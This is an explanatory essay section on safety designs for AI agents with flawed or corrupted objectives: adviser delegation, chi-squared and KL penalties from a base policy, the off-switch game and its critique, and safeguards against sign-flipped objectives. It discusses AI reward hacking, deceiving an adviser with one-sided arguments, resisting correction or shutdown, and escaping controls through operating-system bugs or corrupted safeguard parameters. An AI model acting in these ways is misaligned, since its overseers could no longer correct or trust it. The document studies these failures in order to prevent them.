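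Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, questioned whether this addresses the right danger. He thought it very unlikely that an AI would cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that deliberately works against people. Kosoy answered that most intentional catastrophes are also errors of ignorance. For example, an agent deliberately hacks its own reward channel only because it doesn't know that the hacked reward is corrupt. Her second example was a malign hypothesis within the agent, which predicts everything correctly until a crucial moment and then makes a false prediction that would lead the agent into disaster. A delegating agent would notice that its hypotheses disagree when the stakes are high and would let the adviser decide. The adviser's choice would then count as evidence against the malign hypothesis.

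Kosoy's description fits an agent that treats its reward as evidence about something else. It fits less well if the agent's goal is a fixed reward function, because the adviser's behaviour then cannot teach it a different goal. Shah raised this point, and Kosoy agreed that corrupt states need a modified algorithm, although she considers the modification simple.

Shah also asked whether an agent could fool the adviser. He imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips and builds a complicated gadget, which the adviser doesn't realise is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy expects advisers to avoid complicated plans they don't understand. In her scheme, the adviser would write down her reasoning before acting on such a plan, and the AI would have to write explanations of a kind she could have produced herself. Kosoy doesn't think this is enough, because the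 AI could list every argument for a plan and leave out every argument against it. She hopes to strengthen the scheme with debate, in which somebody presents the other side.

Shah wondered what this adds to having a human review every action. Kosoy said the current version is more or less that, with fewer questions for the human. She would prefer a softer version that limits how far the agent's policy may depart from the adviser's, because real corruption comes in degrees and no adviser avoids all of it.

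### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Developers already impose this kind of soft limit when they penalise a language model for drifting from its original behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that such a limit can make even a poor objective useful. They start from the best uninformed policies, which achieve the contemporary value without any information about the world or people's preferences. The agent may mix these policies in any proportions, and it chooses the mixture that maximises λ times its expected Û, minus the KL divergence from an equal mixture. As in Gans's formula for language models, each policy's weight grows exponentially with its score, and here it is proportional to exp(λ × expected Û). But λ now measures optimisation pressure, so a larger λ makes the agent optimise harder.

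Suppose 100 policies look equally good in advance. In the world that turns out to be real, 50 of them are worth 90, 49 are worth 30, and one is a disaster worth 0. The objective gives the good policies a score of 1, the mediocre ones 0 and the disaster 3. (The figures are invented.)

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7 |
| 1 | 66.8 |
| 2 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 10.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

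The first row shows the contemporary value. The agent exceeds it under slight optimization pressure, because most of what the objective rewards is good, but more pressure leads it to the disaster.

Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' law. They prove that, however few bits about the true utility the designers can convey, some objective within that limit and some positive λ let the agent beat the contemporary value. This holds even when the objective contains far too little information to satisfy their bound for a maximiser. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others in the real world. But the gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't identify which objective or λ will work. A designer's existing, flawed objective may not be one that works.

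*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee that designers can calculate for a given policy. It assumes that the proxy has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The agent may only visit states and actions that the base policy also visits, but it may visit them more or less often. Let G be the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy and Ĝ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

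G ≥ (1/r) × (Ĝ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent has changed the frequencies. It equals the ratio of the agent's frequency for each state and action to the base policy's, averaged over what the agent does, minus 1.

The formula follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. One part moves with the true reward and has weight r. The other is error, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has weight √(1 − r²). By changing the frequencies, the agent can raise the average error by at most √χ² standard deviations. Any proxy gain beyond what this error contributes must come from the true reward.

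For a single decision, the formula also shows how selective a quantiliser can safely be. An agent that keeps the top fraction φ makes the remaining actions 1/φ times as frequent, so χ² is 1/φ − 1. If r is 0.8 and the proxy's scores are normally distributed, sampling from the top fifth raises the proxy by 1.4 standard deviations, and the deduction is 0.6 × √4 = 1.2. The true reward must therefore rise by at least (1.4 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. Sampling from the top twentieth raises the proxy by 2.06, but the deduction grows to 2.62, so the formula no longer rules out a loss.

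An agent that maximises the right-hand side can always get 0 by copying the base policy, so it never has to choose a policy that might be worse. It may not improve on the base policy, because every other policy might have a bound of zero or less. Designers also have to know r, which they can estimate by judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but an error in r undermines the guarantee.

The usual penalty for language models differs from this one partly because it uses KL divergence, which grows slowly as rare behaviour becomes common. In the earlier example, a worthless answer goes from once in a billion times to once in a thousand. That change barely raises the KL divergence, but it raises the chi-squared divergence to about 1,000, so a chi-squared penalty would strongly discourage it.

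The usual penalty also compares actions, whereas the guarantee compares how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. This difference matters for long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One agent gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but its patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, of the penalties that compare only actions, almost none can guarantee a lower limit on the true reward.

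Its experiments compare agents against the base policy. The traffic and diabetes rewards are in thousands, and higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
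| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy, but with the chi-squared penalty they all did better. In the traffic simulation, where the base policy imitated human drivers, the agent without a penalty raised the average speed by blocking the motorway's entry ramps, which left the cars there stuck.

The table makes the penalties look better than they would be in practice, because it shows each at its best strength, which the researchers could identify only by measuring the true reward. Real designers cannot do this, though an exact choice matters less for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, which tended to work over a wider range of strengths. The penalised agents also gave up performance for safety. In the pandemic simulation, they all scored far worse than an agent trained on the true reward, which scored −2.65.

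### Deference and continued learning

Another approach makes the agent unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) restates and criticises the model. In the game, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a human approve or reject it. Rejection amounts to switching the robot off.

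In the standard example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice rejects the booking when its value to her is negative and approves it in the other 60 per cent of cases, when it is worth 30 on average. Asking first is therefore better, with an average value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

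Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot maximising a human's expected utility never loses by deferring to her, provided she approves exactly those actions that are not harmful. The robot strictly gains if it thinks its proposed action could be either good or bad. With such a human, deferring also keeps the outcome at or above the default in every case, not only on average. This requires the human to be available and able to judge the proposal.

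Neth questions whether real agents would satisfy the assumptions, the first of which is that the agent values information. A classic theorem states that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, but it applies only to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that pays special attention to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because the evidence could mislead it. Real agents can also at best approximate correct updating, because it is so hard to compute, and an agent that doubts its own updating can have good reason to reject information.

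The second assumption is that Alice's answer reveals what she wants. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, so that booking at once is worth 40, and that Alice's answer is misleading with probability e. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

which is less than 40 if e is more than about 1.2 per cent. In the first example, where Rob was less sure, the same calculation gives 18 − 26e, and Rob would keep asking until e reached about 31 per cent. An agent that is confident in its judgement therefore stops deferring after much weaker doubts about the human.

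Deferring also differs from learning. With e at 2 per cent, Rob has no objection to hearing Alice's answer, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. That may be sensible if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. If they are not, the agent might permanently change the environment without asking anyone, convinced that people will like it. The game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the right objective, but Neth points out that they have to give the agent the right initial beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

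This argument shows that agents are not guaranteed to defer, but not that they will usually refuse. Neth thinks the probability of refusal is substantial, because misleading answers are common, and adds that a single refusal could be catastrophic. We can't infer from the game or the criticism how often a trained system would refuse, because neither describes how training produces the system's beliefs.

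### Keeping away from a reversed objective

If no design can rule out a corrupted objective, designers can at least try to limit the depth of the fall. A reversed objective is the worst case, because an agent that contains a full description of what people value also contains a full description of what they would find most terrible. A single sign error, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, would then be enough to aim at it. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that designs should stay far away from this possibility, and considers one apparent remedy. Instead of human values, V, the agent maximises

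U = V + W

where W penalises something worthless, such as sheets of paper with a particular code written on them.

An agent that works correctly avoids making such sheets. If an error flips the sign of U, the agent tries to make as many as possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of resources spent on sheets lowers W by 1,000, and each unit spent on making people suffer lowers V by at most 100. The reversed agent would spend all its resources on sheets. It would probably still kill everyone, so this remedy replaces a fate worse than death with extinction but doesn't keep the outcome near the default.

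Yudkowsky concludes that the remedy would not work in this form. The agent would see that nobody would ever make the sheets if W did not mention them, so its own objective would give it a reason to leave W out of any successor it builds. This is an exception to the rule that agents preserve their utility. He suggests having W instead penalise an event that nobody cares about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that removing W would not prevent it. Designers would have to make W weak enough that the agent spends little effort on preventing the event.

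Even the repaired version protects only against an error that flips the whole of U. If the error flips V alone, the agent maximises W − V, so it avoids the decoy and pursues the worst outcome for people. Stuart Armstrong has proposed multiplying instead of adding. In his design, V ranges from 0 to 1, and X is a trivial feature of the world that the agent can set to 1 or −1. An agent that maximises X × V chooses the best world with X = 1, and one that minimises it chooses the same world but with X = −1. This design also fails if the error is inside V, so that bad worlds score 1 and good worlds score 0.

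Researchers disagree about how likely such errors are. In an online discussion of these proposals, one participant imagined a brain-like AI in which a simple module steers a powerful learning module with rewards. If the rewards had the wrong sign from the start, the system would probably learn little and misbehave in obvious ways. If the sign flipped later, the system's goals would change gradually, and it might notice the conflict and alert its programmers. If the sign flipped inside the learning module, the system would also start to avoid useful intermediate steps, such as understanding a problem, and become ineffective.

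Another participant replied that GPT-2 had stayed capable after its sign error. The first participant correctly pointed out that GPT-2 has no such architecture, but this limits his own argument, because developers mostly train current language models as OpenAI trained GPT-2, with a separate model that scores their answers. A sign error in this setup need not damage the skills the model already has. Such an error may still be easy to notice, since testers would quickly see the results in most cases. No one in the discussion had a way to estimate the probability.

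Yudkowsky thinks designers can keep the error unlikely. He argues that any AI powerful enough to be very useful is unavoidably close to one that would destroy the world, so designers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Fates worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, so designers can stay far away from them. He would prefer to leave out the information an AI needs to identify such fates. An early system would do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. People who labelled examples for it would give the same label to death and to anything worse. This conflicts with proposals in which an AI learns as much as it can about what people want, because an agent that had learned all their values could also calculate the reverse.

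### When the corruption reaches the safeguard

Errors can also affect the safeguards themselves. Reversing a quantiliser's objective leaves its limit in place, but an error in φ does not. If φ = 0.2 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping one particular bit changes it to about 10⁻²⁰, which makes the agent practically a maximiser.

A chi-squared penalty is similar. If the penalty keeps χ² at 4, the agent can lose at most √4 = 2 standard deviations of true reward, no matter what has happened to the proxy. The stronger guarantee that it will do at least as well as the base policy is lost, because the correlation the designers measured no longer applies. Deference is more fragile because it depends on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. If an error makes the agent certain of a wrong objective, asking people can only lower its score, and it has the usual reason to resist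 correction.

Kosoy argues that designers want to be able to modify an AI because its first version may be flawed, but a flaw that can ruin the AI's objective can also ruin its willingness to accept modification. She concludes that designers have to assume that some part of the system is sound. For the Hippocratic principle, that part is the AI's information about what the user does and wants. If this information is reliable, the AI has little scope to resist an upgrade. It would need a strategy that stays close to what the user might do anyway and still ends with a favourable report from the user, and such a strategy probably doesn't exist.

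Byrnes doubts that designers could secure that part separately. In the timeline protocol, a powerful learning system has to predict the user's actions and her later assessments. He suspects that any system good enough at this would itself make plans, and might acquire aims other than accurate prediction. Proving that its predictions are accurate would then require solving the problem that the protocol was supposed to avoid. Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers have much more evidence for their assumptions than anyone has about the aims of future AI systems.

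Her proofs also cover only what the AI sends through its intended output. An AI that exploited a bug in its operating system could act without going through the quantiliser or the adviser. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, but this is extremely slow.
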